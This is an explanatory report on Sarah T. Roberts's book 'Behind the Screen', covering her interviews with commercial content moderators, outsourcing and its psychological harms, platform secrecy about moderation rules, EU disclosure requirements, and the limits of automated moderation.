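# Sarah T. Roberts's "Behind the Screen": its claims about content moderators and how they were received

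## The book, the fieldwork and the four kinds of moderation job

*Behind the Screen* (2019), by Sarah T. Roberts, is a study of the people paid to decide which posts stay on social media. Roberts teaches information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the book grew out of interviews with these workers in the United States and abroad. She argues that the large platforms could not operate without these workers, and that the companies spread the work across contractors and subcontractors, which weakens the companies' responsibility for the workers. She also argues that the companies keep both the workers and the rules they apply out of public view.

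Roberts calls this work commercial content moderation, or CCM. Gerrard (2020), reviewing the book in *New Media & Society*, quotes the definition on its first page, which describes CCM as the screening of material uploaded to social media sites "on behalf of the firms that solicit user participation". The most important part of this definition is that CCM workers, called moderators in this report, act for a company that invites people to post and needs their posts to suit its brand and advertisers and comply with the law.

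### From upload to decision

Roberts's 2014 doctoral dissertation, also titled *Behind the Screen*, describes in detail how a post reaches a moderator. The account comes from three people who worked at MegaTech, her pseudonym for a large Silicon Valley firm that hosts video. A user uploaded a video and it went live. If another user objected and clicked the flag button beneath it, the video went first through automatic filters, which checked for pornography, among other things. If the software neither cleared nor removed the video, it joined a queue for human review. Copyright complaints went through a separate automated process and rarely reached the moderators.

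Moderators pulled videos from the queue in batches of ten. The screen showed each video as a set of thirty or forty stills, so a moderator could often decide without pressing play. Keyboard shortcuts corresponded to the company's rules. Max Breen, one of the three, estimated that by the end of his contract he spent one to three seconds on each video. Videos of people talking took longer, because a man speaking to a webcam for fifteen minutes might turn to hate speech at any point and somebody had to watch. Moderators took down videos that broke a rule and left the others up. Caitlyn Brooks, the newest of the three, said the team tried to look at every flagged video within about an hour.

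Some companies screen posts before publication instead. The choice depends on the kind of material a site invites and how much risk its owner will tolerate. Roberts (2016), in *Commercial Content Moderation*, points out that when a company waits for flags, posts stay on the site by default. People have usually seen the offending material before a moderator does, and the whole process depends on users who file reports without pay.

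### Where the project came from

Roberts had worked in information technology for about fifteen years before she returned to university. In the summer of 2010, as a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, she read a short *New York Times* report about Caleris, a call-centre company in rural Iowa whose hourly staff screened photos and videos for websites. The report described burnout and psychological trouble among people who did such work. She sent it to friends and professors, many of whom studied the internet. In a later talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, also titled *Behind the Screen*, she recalled that colleagues said they had never heard of companies hiring people to do this, and then asked whether computers did it.

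She coined "commercial content moderation" that year, UCLA reports, to distinguish this paid work from the older practice of volunteer moderation. Roberts had spent years on the text-only bulletin boards of the early 1990s, where volunteers did the moderating. Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019) reports her recollection that moderators belonged to the communities they moderated, and that participants knew and respected their role. Their job was to maintain the group's own norms. In her dissertation, though, she calls the arrangement tedious and often contentious, and cites cases of harassment and deliberate abuse in the same kinds of space. Paid moderation changed whom the moderator answered to and whether users could see that a moderator was there. Business ownership doesn't explain the difference, since volunteers had moderated for commercial firms too.

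One of her interviewees, Melinda Green (Melinda Graham in the book), had been both a volunteer and a paid moderator. She had volunteered on large, quarrelsome forums on a blogging site, and in 2007 and 2008 she was paid to moderate comments forty hours a week at a news company that Roberts calls YouNews. There she had no moderator's badge or official account, and she could delete comments but not openly answer them. When she used a pseudonym to explain a deletion, users abused her and accused her of censorship. Volunteer moderators no doubt took abuse too, but they could reply as recognised moderators.

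### The fieldwork

It took Roberts two years to get her first interview. From mid-2010 she searched Google every quarter for companies that advertised moderation services, both to map the trade and to find workers. She first tried to recruit workers from Caleris by putting up flyers and talking to public librarians in the area, but nobody volunteered. In June 2012 she used her own contacts on the US East Coast to reach a former moderator and a former executive from an online news company, and interviewed both in person. Another chance contact led to MegaTech, where three current and former contractors spoke to her over Skype between August 2012 and January 2013. The last two interviewees came from a Canadian company she calls OnlineExperts. Its chief operations officer answered a cold email and gave her a list of moderators to choose from. She picked one who lived in Scotland, so a manager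 helped determine which worker she met.

The dissertation has seven interviews in all, conducted over about eight months. According to Akgul's review in the *LSE Review of Books*, the book adds interviews with five workers in Eastwood City, a business district in Metro Manila. Neither Akgul nor Gerrard gives a total for the book, but it is at least twelve if Roberts kept all seven earlier interviews.

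Both reviewers say the interviews covered Silicon Valley, rural Iowa, Canada, Mexico, India and the Philippines, and Akgul says the fieldwork lasted eight years. This list is broader than the interviews in the dissertation. Canada and Mexico are both represented there by one company, OnlineExperts, which was based in Canada and whose operations chief, Rick Roth, spoke to Roberts by video from his home in Mexico. The dissertation has no interviews from Iowa, and its information on India comes from MegaTech's contractors, who described a team there that had taken over part of their queue. Roberts may have filled some of these gaps between 2014 and 2019, as she did in the Philippines, but the list does not show that she studied all six places in equal depth.

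Several moderators broke nondisclosure agreements by talking to Roberts and could have lost their jobs for it, so she gave every person and company a pseudonym and spoke with the moderators outside working hours, while they were at home. The pseudonyms seem to have hidden the companies' identities. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Roberts said that people from about six different firms had told her they were certain their own company was the one she called MegaTech.

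Roberts used grounded theory, in which a researcher builds a theory from the material instead of starting with one and testing it. She worked from thirteen open questions about how people came to the job, what a typical day involved, what made them proud and how the work made them feel. She chose not to ask moderators about the worst thing they had ever seen, which is the question most journalists would put first. She reasoned that the press was already covering that side of the story and that asking might itself do harm. Gerrard calls this "an admirably ethical decision" and notes that examples came up anyway. The omission limits what the interviews can establish. They show that moderators meet violent and abusive material, and some of what it does to people, but not how often any particular kind turns up.

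### Four kinds of job

Roberts sorts moderation work into four kinds, according to where people do it and who employs them. She introduced this classification in her dissertation and sets it out again in the book's second chapter.

| Kind | Worksite | Employer | Contract | Pay | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The platform's or site's own premises | The platform itself, or a staffing firm | Anything from permanent to fixed-term or part-time | Usually the best of the four; hourly at MegaTech | Three from MegaTech, two from the news company |
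| Boutique | The firm's offices or workers' homes, in any country | A small firm that looks after other companies' online presence | Permanent, or by the job | About $10 an hour at OnlineExperts | Two from OnlineExperts |
| Call-centre | Large centres, many of them open around the clock | An outsourcing company with several clients | Employment by the outsourcer, which holds the client's contract | Varies by country; low and hourly in the United States | Five in Manila, in the book only |
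| Microlabour | Anywhere with an internet connection | None in the usual sense | One task at a time | As little as one US cent per image | None in the dissertation |

"In-house" is the label most likely to mislead, because it refers to where moderators worked, not who employed them. MegaTech's moderators worked on its campus, but Breen, for one, was employed by a contracting firm. The moderators had one-year terms and could work one more year after a compulsory three-month break. Green fits the category even less well. Roberts classes the news company as in-house, but Green was a contractor who moderated from her home in Los Angeles.

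Boutique firms sell moderation to companies whose main business is something else. One British example in the dissertation is eModeration, whose clients included LEGO and the bank HSBC. These firms write posts as well as remove them. OnlineExperts, which had about 260 staff and no offices, ran clients' Facebook pages in the voice of the brand, and its workers sometimes posed as ordinary customers to start conversations. A moderator there might handle several clients in one shift, each with its own rules about what to allow.

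Call-centre companies sold moderation alongside telephone support. They already had the staff, bandwidth and night shifts. They competed on culture as well as price. Caleris used the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India", while Filipino firms advertised their workers' command of American English. The Manila moderators in the book had hourly quotas to meet, and Akgul describes them answering calls and checking profiles for a dating app with millions of users.

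Microlabour platforms break moderation into very small tasks. In October 2011 a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people bid for small online jobs, offered one cent for judging one possibly offensive image. Of the four kinds of job, this one has the least evidence behind it. Akgul writes that Roberts's interviewees represent the whole spectrum of work situations, and Gerrard describes the book's fourth chapter as covering boutique and microlabour workers. The matching chapter of the dissertation, however, is about OnlineExperts and YouNews, and Green, like the moderators at OnlineExperts, earned an hourly wage. In 2014 Roberts said she had not yet reached anyone in microlabour or in the overseas call centres. She knew about microlabour from the task websites, from other scholars, and from the journalist Adrian Chen, who in 2012 published accounts by people who had screened Facebook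 posts through oDesk, a freelancing site. So she drew up the four kinds largely from company websites and the trade press, and had interviewed people in only two of them.

The classification is still useful because it shows that people with very different employers and pay do much the same work, and that one company can use several arrangements at once, as MegaTech did. By the time Josh Santos, the third of its contractors, was finishing his year, the company had sent most flags for spam and pornography to the team in India and kept the harder cases in California.

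The book's middle chapters follow the same division. After an introduction, the first chapter covers how the subject came to light and the second covers the nature of the work. The third, "Screening in Silicon Valley", is about MegaTech. The fourth, "I Call Myself a Sin-Eater", takes its title from Green's description of herself and covers the boutique firm and the news site. The fifth, "Modern Heroes", is about Manila, and the sixth, "Digital Humanity", closes the book.

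### How many moderators there are

In 2014 Roberts could not say how many people worked as content moderators. Executives in the business told her they couldn't either, and there was no trade association to ask. By 2019 she estimated that there were about 100,000 worldwide. She explained at the Council on Foreign Relations that she had looked only at the figures Google and Facebook had begun to publish about their own moderation workforces, which ran to tens of thousands. She thought her estimate might be too low because many other companies also accept uploads.

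The figure is an extrapolation, and Roberts presented it as one, but others tend to repeat it without the hedge. Akgul gives "more than 100,000", as does the publisher's description of the book, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces. The order of magnitude is still believable. UCLA's *Who watches out for the watchers*, a 2017 interview with Roberts, mentions that Facebook alone was then adding 3,000 screeners to an existing 4,500.

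To count moderators accurately, researchers would also have to decide which workers to include. Roberts gave the example of one person who works in "community management" and another who prepares data to train machine-learning software. Both might be doing commercial content moderation, but they might not recognise each other as colleagues.

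## How outsourcing and the work itself harm moderators

According to Roberts, most moderators do not work directly for the platforms whose posts they screen. She argues that this arrangement harms them, in addition to any harm from the posts themselves.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Roberts said that firms considered moderation "mission critical" and would not operate without it. But it was also a cost centre, which spends money and earns none, and managers had long treated it as an afterthought. Companies therefore had good reason to outsource it. A contractor can hire or dismiss staff without the platform hiring or dismissing anyone, and a contractor in a poorer country costs even less.

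Moderators hired through contractors get short contracts and often no health insurance. Psychological harm may take months or years to appear, by which time the contract may have ended. A former moderator who falls ill has no insurance from the job to pay for treatment, and the platform can say the moderator never worked for it. Roberts calls these arrangements "a series of distancing moves designed to create a plausible deniability" (p. 127, quoted in Gerrard).

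The word "designed" is harder to support than the rest of the passage. Roberts first wrote the passage in her dissertation, where it referred only to MegaTech. She reasoned that a company rich enough to hire almost anyone must have chosen temporary contractors deliberately. But the contractors she interviewed there could only guess at the company's motives. Breen's charitable explanation was that nobody should do the job for more than a year, but he also thought people who stayed longer would strike or quit. Santos suspected the company wanted to replace people before they slowed down, since he had done his own best work after four or five months. The company's intent would make no difference to the position of a moderator whose symptoms appeared after the contract ended.

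### The MegaTech graduates

The job paid Santos three times what he had earned as a restaurant server, and Breen thought the pay was good for a first job, but it did not include health insurance. Every day Breen passed a climbing wall in the lobby that he could not use, because the company's insurance did not cover contractors. Caitlyn Brooks had heard of a medical plan that included one session with a psychiatrist, "which is like nothing", she said.

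Breen reviewed 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day. He told Roberts that he handled stress well, then said he had gained weight, drunk more and tried to break up with his girlfriend before he realised he was redirecting his trouble at work towards her. The worst period was the Arab Spring, the uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa that began in late 2010, when people uploaded a great deal of gore. Almost a year after he left, memories of particular videos still occasionally came back without warning, and he called the damage permanent.

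Santos described a video from Syria in which a bomb had killed some twenty children at a school. But he also called his year at MegaTech one of the least stressful of his life, and said he would probably do the job full-time if he could. Roberts distrusts such reassurances. All three MegaTech moderators told her that the work had little effect on them, then told stories that suggested otherwise. She points out that admitting to struggling would mean admitting they could not do the job. Her explanation fits Breen well. Santos is harder to judge, because he may have found the video devastating and still preferred the job to waiting tables.

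By Santos's account, the short contracts also damaged the friendships that made the videos bearable. Breen relied on his colleagues, who went to pub quizzes together and stayed after work to play board games. A year later, Santos said, people were competing for permanent jobs, which came with a white badge, and the team no longer ate lunch together. Breen knew of only one or two contractors who had ever got a permanent job.

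### Melinda Green, the "sin eater"

Green moderated comments for the news site, so most of what upset her was text. She read racist, homophobic and misogynist abuse all day, much of it aimed at people like her. She told Roberts that she cried a lot and "felt dirty all the time". She slipped out of classes to check the site and worked well beyond her forty hours, because she could not bear to leave up a comment that might hurt somebody else.

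Green called herself a sin eater. Roberts later explained that in English and Welsh folklore, a sin eater was a poor villager who took on a dead person's sins by eating bread that had been passed over the body. Green felt that she was absorbing abuse in much the same way, and to no purpose, since the people whose comments she deleted would post them somewhere else. Four years after leaving the job, she still thought it had contributed to her depression and isolation, and she suspected new acquaintances of secretly despising her.

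Her case is good evidence of harm but weaker evidence for the distancing argument. She was a contractor, but she got the job through her partner, who worked at the company, and she believed this connection had raised her wage. Her main complaint was how little power she had over the comments.

### Manila and the hourly quota

Roberts explains the Manila moderators' jobs partly through the history of the Philippines. The United States ruled the country for almost half a century, which helps to explain the American English that Filipino firms advertise. In the book she writes of "military, economic and cultural dominance" (p. 183). Special economic zones also attract foreign companies. Akgul notes that they offer tax exemptions, cheap contract labour, reliable electricity and plenty of bandwidth.

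Gerrard notes, citing page 181, that the Philippines had recently overtaken India as the call-centre capital of the world, with a tenth of India's population. Jacobin reports that people there took moderation jobs when they could not get more competitive call-centre posts. They also had to judge material from outside their everyday language and culture. However, in a *New Yorker* interview with Isaac Chotiner, quoted at length in the blog post *The soft underbelly of social media*, Roberts said she did not want to say that everyone in the Philippines who does this work is exploited. She added that familiarity with the United States had worked in most Filipinos' favour.

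Drake Pineda, a moderator, said his quota was about 150 tickets an hour, and a colleague said it had once been 100. The workers attributed the increase partly to competition from cheaper services in India. The higher quota cut the time for each ticket from 36 seconds to 24 and, if the hourly wage stayed the same, reduced pay per ticket by a third.

Akgul also reports that the staff had shrunk from 105 people to 24. If everyone met the quota, 105 people would have cleared 10,500 tickets an hour at the old rate, and 24 would clear 3,600 at the new one. The faster pace made up for only a small part of the lost staff, so most of the work had presumably gone elsewhere.

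At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2019, Roberts gave a different figure, saying that moderators in the Philippines used to have about thirty seconds per item and now had ten to twelve, which means 2.5 to 3 times the output. She did not explain the difference. The workers may have been describing different employers or tasks, since a dating profile and a violent video may take different amounts of time to review. The quotas in the book are safer to cite because the moderators stated them directly.

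Manila's hourly quota makes it much harder for moderators to leave their desks. In California, Santos could do so whenever he liked. The difference isn't only speed, since 150 tickets an hour comes to 1,200 over eight hours, which is fewer than the videos Breen reviewed in a day.

### Whether the images or the job do the damage

Gore was the worst part of the work for Breen, but Green suffered from written abuse and from having no power to answer it. Jacobin reports that some of the people Roberts interviewed named falling wages, insecurity and a lack of benefits as the worst parts. Software that hides the images might be enough if they cause nearly all the harm. But if the job itself causes much of it, better software alone would leave many moderators unwell, and they would also need better contracts.

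The effects of outsourcing are difficult to separate from those of the work itself, because an employer decides how much of the material a moderator sees and what help is available afterwards. Roberts's interviews cannot separate them or show how common harm is. She spoke to only about a dozen people and did not give them a standard psychological questionnaire. She had no comparison group and no record of their health before they took the job. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk to her, while the worst affected may have wanted to forget the work. Roberts wrote in 2014 that the long-term effects were unknown and that researchers would have to follow moderators over time.

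For some years the research consisted mostly of reviews and small interview studies. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, reviewed ways to help moderators and to test that help. The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* pointed out that nobody had established baseline rates of trauma-related conditions among moderators. Spence, in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, recommended that employers learn from comparable professions whose staff are at risk of burnout and vicarious (secondary) trauma. There are still few studies, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found little agreement among them on what to measure.

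Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, came closer to measuring how common these harms are. They gave questionnaires to 166 moderators at an international contractor and studied 45 workers in the United States, including data labellers or technical-support workers for comparison. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the clinical cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% did so for depression. The researchers conducted full diagnostic interviews with the US sample. The moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the other workers', a very large difference, and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

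There were few US moderators, though, possibly only 19, since one end of each range the researchers report matches a whole number out of 19 (5 for PTSD, 8 for depression). These moderators were also about twice as likely as the comparison group to have ever had major depression. Some of those episodes may have come before the job, so moderation may not have caused the whole difference.

On whether images or working conditions harm moderators, Gauthier and colleagues concluded that "exposure dose alone" did not explain who became ill. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture tended to be more depressed. Ongoing stress, negative thoughts and a habit of avoiding problems were associated with worse symptoms in both samples, and still were at a three-month follow-up. These findings partly support Roberts. However, depression produces negative thoughts and may make people judge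 their workplace harshly, so some of these apparent causes may be symptoms. The researchers also acknowledge in *I've Seen Enough* that they had made no predictions about which factors would matter, so the pattern needs confirming.

The most informative survey on outsourced work comes from Africa. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta or TikTok content, and interviewed 15 of them. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress, 55% scored in the severe or moderate-to-severe range, including 78% of Meta moderators and 47% of TikTok moderators. Average distress was well above the level earlier surveys had found among moderators elsewhere. Interviewees blamed poor pay, toxic workplaces and failed wellness programmes as well as the content, and some migrant workers had expired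 work permits.

These percentages don't describe African moderators in general, because the researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with complaints may be more common. They found more distress among former moderators than among current ones, which fits Roberts's argument about delayed harm, but people may leave because they are already unwell. The researchers also avoided recruiting current Meta moderators, for fear that the company would scrutinise them, so only the TikTok group allows a fair comparison between former and current moderators.

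The images themselves also matter. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Spence and colleagues, mostly of moderators in Europe, which found that those who saw graphic content daily had more distress and lower well-being. The evidence best fits the view that graphic material harms moderators and that bad working conditions worsen the harm. No study has yet shown how much each contributes.

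### Moderators in court

The Psychologist reports that moderators who developed PTSD on the job have sued Microsoft and Facebook. The Microsoft moderators were direct employees, so their case does not test the distancing argument. Roberts noted that Microsoft would have had a hard time denying that they were employees, because it had already lost a dispute over long-term staff it called contractors.

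Facebook outsourced much of its American moderation to call centres, but it still agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a suit by moderators. The settlement did not establish whether a court would have held the company responsible. The sum was small for the industry, where companies pay a single contractor up to $500 million a year for this work, according to press reports cited in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*.

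In Kenya, moderators have brought cases against both the platforms and their outsourcing companies. Facebook hired Samasource, now called Sama, in early 2019, and the firm moved moderators to Kenya from across sub-Saharan Africa. In December 2024 *The Guardian* cited a medical report in which more than 140 Facebook moderators were diagnosed with severe PTSD. These moderators were not a random sample, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate of PTSD among Kenyan moderators as a whole. In 2026, Abdelkadir and colleagues described the moderators' legal action as still under way.

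### What might help

When Roberts asked moderators what would improve the job, their first answer was better pay, which she took partly as a request for respect. In May 2019 Facebook announced a minimum of $15 an hour for its American contract moderators, with more in expensive cities. It did not cover moderators in Manila. Google said it would reach a $15 minimum by 2022. Roberts also wants moderators to have proper benefits. Breen also wanted them to have a route to a permanent job and to be told what happened after they reported a child in danger or a suicide threat.

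Moderators can be offered counselling and still get little good from it. MegaTech had promised Breen some form of counselling, but nobody told him how to get it, and a counsellor first came two weeks before he left. By Santos's time a psychologist visited regularly, but sessions were voluntary. Some workers told Roberts that to attend they had to leave the queue and walk past their boss and colleagues, so everyone would know they were struggling. They would have preferred compulsory sessions for all.

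Compulsory sessions also have problems. Brooks distrusted the psychologists and left a group session more stressed than when she arrived. Later evidence on wellness services is also mixed. In a 2025 survey of moderators at an Asian outsourcing company, cited by Abdelkadir and colleagues, 60.6% said that the service made them feel valued or heard, which measures their satisfaction with it rather than their recovery. The African moderators found their own programmes ineffective.

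Roberts also suggested that software could blur images or show them in black and white until moderators asked to see more. Some moderators already got a similar effect by squinting, which let them judge how much blood an image contained without seeing it clearly. In experiments with Mechanical Turk workers, interactive blurring reduced the emotional impact without making people slower or less accurate. It is still unknown whether blurring would protect someone who does the job for a year.

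Her other proposal was to let moderators refuse a category, such as child abuse, on days when they could not face it. Moderators at the African outsourcing companies could not skip even the most graphic items. Managers would also have to adjust the quotas, because a moderator in Manila who refused one kind of ticket would still have to process 150 others every hour. When MegaTech sent spam and pornography to India, Santos's team lost more than half its volume, including the quick decisions that had kept up its scores.

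## Why platforms hide the rules and the workers, and whether machines can replace them

Roberts argues that platforms moderate mainly to protect their brands. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she compared them with a television network, which would never let passing New Yorkers in and broadcast whatever they chose to do. YouTube's slogan, "Broadcast Yourself", suggested something close to that, but moderators decided what stayed up and what came down, under rules the company had written for its own purposes.

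American law leaves companies free to do this. Sylvain (2019) explains in *Recovering Tech's Humanity* that under Section 230, a provision of a 1996 statute, platforms have no legal duty to remove most of what their users post. But they usually have business reasons to moderate. Julie Mora-Blanco, who joined YouTube's ten-person moderation team in 2006, told Type Investigations a decade later that the job was "to keep us from becoming a shock site". The team's instructions fitted on one sheet of paper.

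But shocking material also draws viewers, and platforms sell advertisers access to them. In her 2016 chapter, Roberts describes moderators as caught between the two pressures. While rewatching violent videos for the chapter, she noticed that advertisements ran before several of them, and she concluded that the decision about what stays up "must, at some level, be a monetary one". The advertisements prove that YouTube could earn money from the videos, but they don't prove that it kept them for that reason.

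Josh Santos gave Roberts stronger evidence from MegaTech. He said the company let Al-Qaeda post videos and wrote a policy on foreign terrorist organisations only after a newspaper, he thought the *New York Times*, reported it. In his experience the rules changed only when there was a legal or public-relations problem. Max Breen said the company was more lenient with "partners", users who received a share of the advertising revenue from their videos. An ordinary user got a strike for breaking a rule and was banned after three. If a valuable partner broke one, the company might instead explain the problem and ask the partner to remove the video. As far as Breen knew, it never left a partner's objectionable video up.

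### The blackface rule

MegaTech's public guidelines were vague, which Breen said gave the company "wiggle room". Its internal policy was dozens of pages long. SecPol (Security and Policy), a group of four or five permanent employees who ranked above the moderators, wrote it. Moderators sent SecPol videos that the rules didn't cover or seemed to get wrong, and the two teams discussed them at a weekly meeting.

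Under one rule, blackface, in which performers darken their skin to caricature Black people, did not count as hate speech by default. Breen, who is white, objected repeatedly and told Roberts he had "probably ten meltdowns about that". SecPol always listened but never changed the rule. Santos, who worked there later, said permanent staff told contractors they had as much say over policy as anyone else, which he called "not true at all".

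Roberts sees the blackface rule as partly a commercial choice. If most users thought a platform too strict, some might leave, and the platform would have a smaller audience to offer advertisers. But Breen did not report SecPol's reasons, and all of Roberts's MegaTech interviewees were contractors. SecPol may simply have believed in a broad right to free speech. Whatever the motive, the company had deliberately allowed blackface, and viewers could not have known that. Facebook banned blackface caricatures in August 2020, so a large platform could adopt the rule Breen wanted.

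### Footage from the Arab Spring

During the Arab Spring, Breen's team left up many very gory videos that they would normally have removed, because activists in those countries had nowhere else to post them. The team put these videos behind a warning and asked viewers to confirm they were over 18. Context mattered too, and Breen thought that documentary footage of the monk who burned himself to death in Vietnam would probably be acceptable, while a video glorifying a school shooting would not.

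By the time Santos and Caitlyn Brooks worked there, MegaTech was treating footage from Syria the same way, but it removed very similar footage from the drug war in Mexico, including murders and interrogations of hostages. SecPol told Santos that the drug war wasn't newsworthy enough. He called this a double standard and attributed it to one member of SecPol who cared strongly about the Middle East. Brooks had noticed the difference but didn't know the reason.

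In her dissertation, Roberts argues that SecPol made these decisions from an American point of view and could end up supporting US foreign policy, whether or not it meant to. Santos's more mundane explanation, which nothing in the interviews rules out, is worrying in a different way, because one employee's interests may have determined which country's dead the world could see.

YouTube had faced a similar decision in June 2009, when a video was uploaded showing the death of Neda Agha-Soltan, a young woman shot during protests in Iran. Mora-Blanco told Type Investigations that her team couldn't tell from the guidelines whether to remove it. They kept it because of its political importance, and within a day YouTube had created an exemption for newsworthy violence and an engineer had built a warning screen. The video was also drawing heavy traffic to competing sites, so keeping it served YouTube's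 interest as well as the public's. Brand management explains the change of policy on Al-Qaeda well, but it is less convincing as a full account of what people like Mora-Blanco thought they were doing.

### The argument over secrecy

Companies' main argument for hiding their rules is that people who know exactly what is banned will post material just short of it. Breen accepted this. Type Investigations found in its interviews that executives also wanted to protect proprietary methods, limit their liability, stay free to react quickly and shield staff from public anger. Brian Fishman, then Facebook's policy director for dangerous organisations, told The Intercept that the company kept its list of banned groups and people secret because of security, legal risk and the need to stop groups from getting round the rules.

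The legal reason is the most doubtful of these. Just Security's *So What Does Facebook Take Down?* disputes Facebook's repeated suggestion that US law obliges it to remove praise for groups the government has designated as terrorists. The fear of evasion is more reasonable, at least for precise thresholds. Roberts has described rules requiring moderators to delete an image if flesh tones fill more than a certain share of it, and anyone who knew the figure could crop a picture to fit. But this fear doesn't justify hiding the rule on blackface, because publishing it would only have told people that they could post something the platform already allowed.

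Roberts believes companies kept moderation out of sight partly because "they didn't want to be accountable". Users can't campaign against a rule they have never seen. She also argues that hiding moderation decisions makes whatever remains on a site look natural. Someone who came across a blackface video on MegaTech might have assumed that no one had noticed it, or that this was what people liked to watch.

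Hiding the workers is harder to defend than hiding the rules, because knowing that a person applies a rule doesn't by itself help anyone evade it. Nondisclosure agreements stopped moderators from describing their conditions to outsiders and, Roberts thinks, made distressing work harder to bear. Powell and Van Buren, in *Invisible Workers on the Global Assembly Line*, report Roberts as saying that companies deliberately made the job alienating to prevent organising and whistle-blowing. The MegaTech interviews don't establish that intent. Breen had friends on his team, and he kept quiet at home mainly because he didn't want to burden his girlfriend.

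In *Digital detritus*, Roberts (2018) calls this mixture of secrecy and vague rules the "logic of opacity". Her main example is *The Terror of War*, the photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack. Facebook removed it from Norwegian users' pages in 2016 and put it back after protests, including one from the country's prime minister. Roberts argues that platforms ultimately decide whether to keep a post based on its value to them, while users, who can't see the reasoning, reach very different conclusions about how the site works. In a later chapter, *Abuse*, Roberts (2021) cites research by Sarah Myers West, who found that users invent "folk theories" to explain why their posts disappeared.

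When someone raised the same photograph at the Council on Foreign Relations, Roberts replied by describing a 22-year-old graduate in Manila with ten seconds to decide. Time pressure probably wasn't the problem. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, explains that the removal followed a specific internal rule and was not a mistake. Under that rule, a moderator with ten minutes should have reached the same decision. If Facebook had published the rule, historians and news editors could have objected to it before anyone applied it to the photograph.

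### What companies now have to disclose

In 2016, Type Investigations reported that no major platform had published its internal guidelines. The following year, *The Guardian* obtained and published some of Facebook's guidelines. In *Facebook can't moderate in secret any more*, Gillespie responded that the company had made so many special distinctions and exceptions that it needed to rethink the whole system in public. In April 2018, Facebook published the guidelines its moderators used to enforce its standards. It also let users appeal against the removal of individual posts for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence.

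This was a large change from MegaTech's practice, since users could now read many of the definitions that moderators worked from. Facebook still kept its list of dangerous organisations and individuals secret, so users could read that praise for a listed group was forbidden but could not check which groups were listed. The Intercept published a leaked copy of the list in 2021.

The European Union has since required platforms to disclose much more. Its Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Companies must explain their moderation policies and tools in plain language, including how they use algorithms and human review. When a platform removes a post, it must normally tell the user why and say whether it used automation. It must also send these explanations to a public database, with personal data removed.

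Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report on their moderation twice a year. They must state how many people they assign to moderation for each official EU language, along with these people's qualifications, language skills, training and support. They must also give error rates for their automated systems. Since July 2025, companies have had to collect data in a standard format, which makes it easier to compare them. The first reports in that format were due in early 2026.

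These reports address part of Roberts's complaint. A reader can find out, for example, whether a platform has any moderators who read Maltese. But the Act does not require companies to publish moderators' pay, their hourly quotas or how many of them fall ill. The language figures also cover only moderation for the EU, so they may not include a moderator in Manila who screens posts for American users.

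### What software could and could not judge

When Roberts's book came out, executives at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were presenting artificial intelligence as the answer to offensive posts (Vanian, 2019). Roberts doubted that it was. In 2010, when she began her research, she asked a computer-vision researcher at Illinois whether software could do the moderators' job. He pointed at an oak table and said his laboratory was still trying to get a computer to recognise it as a table. Roberts acknowledged that the technology had come a long way by 2019, but she still expected companies to need human moderators.

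She made an exception for material that somebody had already identified. PhotoDNA, which the computer scientist Hany Farid developed with Microsoft, converts a known image of child sexual abuse into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The software calculates a hash for each new upload and compares it with those in a database. It can find a match even if the image has been cropped, compressed or otherwise edited. Farid reported that in 2016 a database of about 80,000 images led to more than ten million removals without one disputed case. Moderators did not have to look at those pictures again.

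PhotoDNA can't recognise a newly made image because there is nothing to match it with, so somebody has to look at it first. Roberts thought the same difficulty applied to posts whose meaning depended on a symbol, a joke or local knowledge. She also said that moderators could keep many detailed rules and exceptions in mind at once, which computers did badly. Few companies could afford to build the necessary software, and for many "it's just cheaper to get humans".

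Roberts's least intuitive point was that automated detection could create more work for people. Suppose users upload 100 million posts and 100,000 of them break the rules. A detector that catches 90% of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce 90,000 correct flags and 999,000 false alarms. If moderators check every flag, they will have to review more than a million posts, of which only about one in twelve breaks a rule. If the software deletes the flagged posts automatically instead, it will remove nearly a million harmless ones.

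### Moderators as trainers

Moderators also help to build the software that may replace them. Each time a moderator removes a post for hate speech, the company gains a labelled example. Engineers can train a classifier on millions of these examples to predict what a moderator would decide. In *Préface*, written for the French edition of the book, Casilli (2020) says it is hard to tell where moderation stops and the training of AI begins. He mentions workers who rate Google's search results, which improves the ranking and also filters out malicious sites. Some people now do similar labelling for chatbots.

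Software trained on moderators' work also learns the company's rules. A classifier trained on MegaTech's decisions would have learned to leave blackface up, even though Breen objected to it. It would also have learned any mistakes moderators made in the few seconds they spent on each video. Roberts told The Verge that industry insiders could not foresee a time without human moderators, partly because people have to train the machines (quoted in Mind Matters, *Will AI Take Over Content Moderation?*, 2022).

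### The pandemic

In March 2020, lockdowns sent moderators home. Most couldn't work from home, Casilli explains, because of the sensitive material and their confidentiality agreements. The platforms relied more on software instead, and all warned of problems. Twitter said its automated systems lacked context, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted the shortage of human reviewers had affected his company's results. About a month into lockdown, Facebook wanted its moderators back in the office before most other staff.

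YouTube chose to remove more videos and accept more mistakes. It took down 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from about 6 million in the previous quarter. Users who appealed won about half the time, up from one in four before. YouTube then brought back more human review. At Facebook, the effect depended on the kind of material. It acted on more than twice as many hate-speech posts as in the previous quarter, but only about half as many posts about suicide and self-harm, for which it relied more on people.

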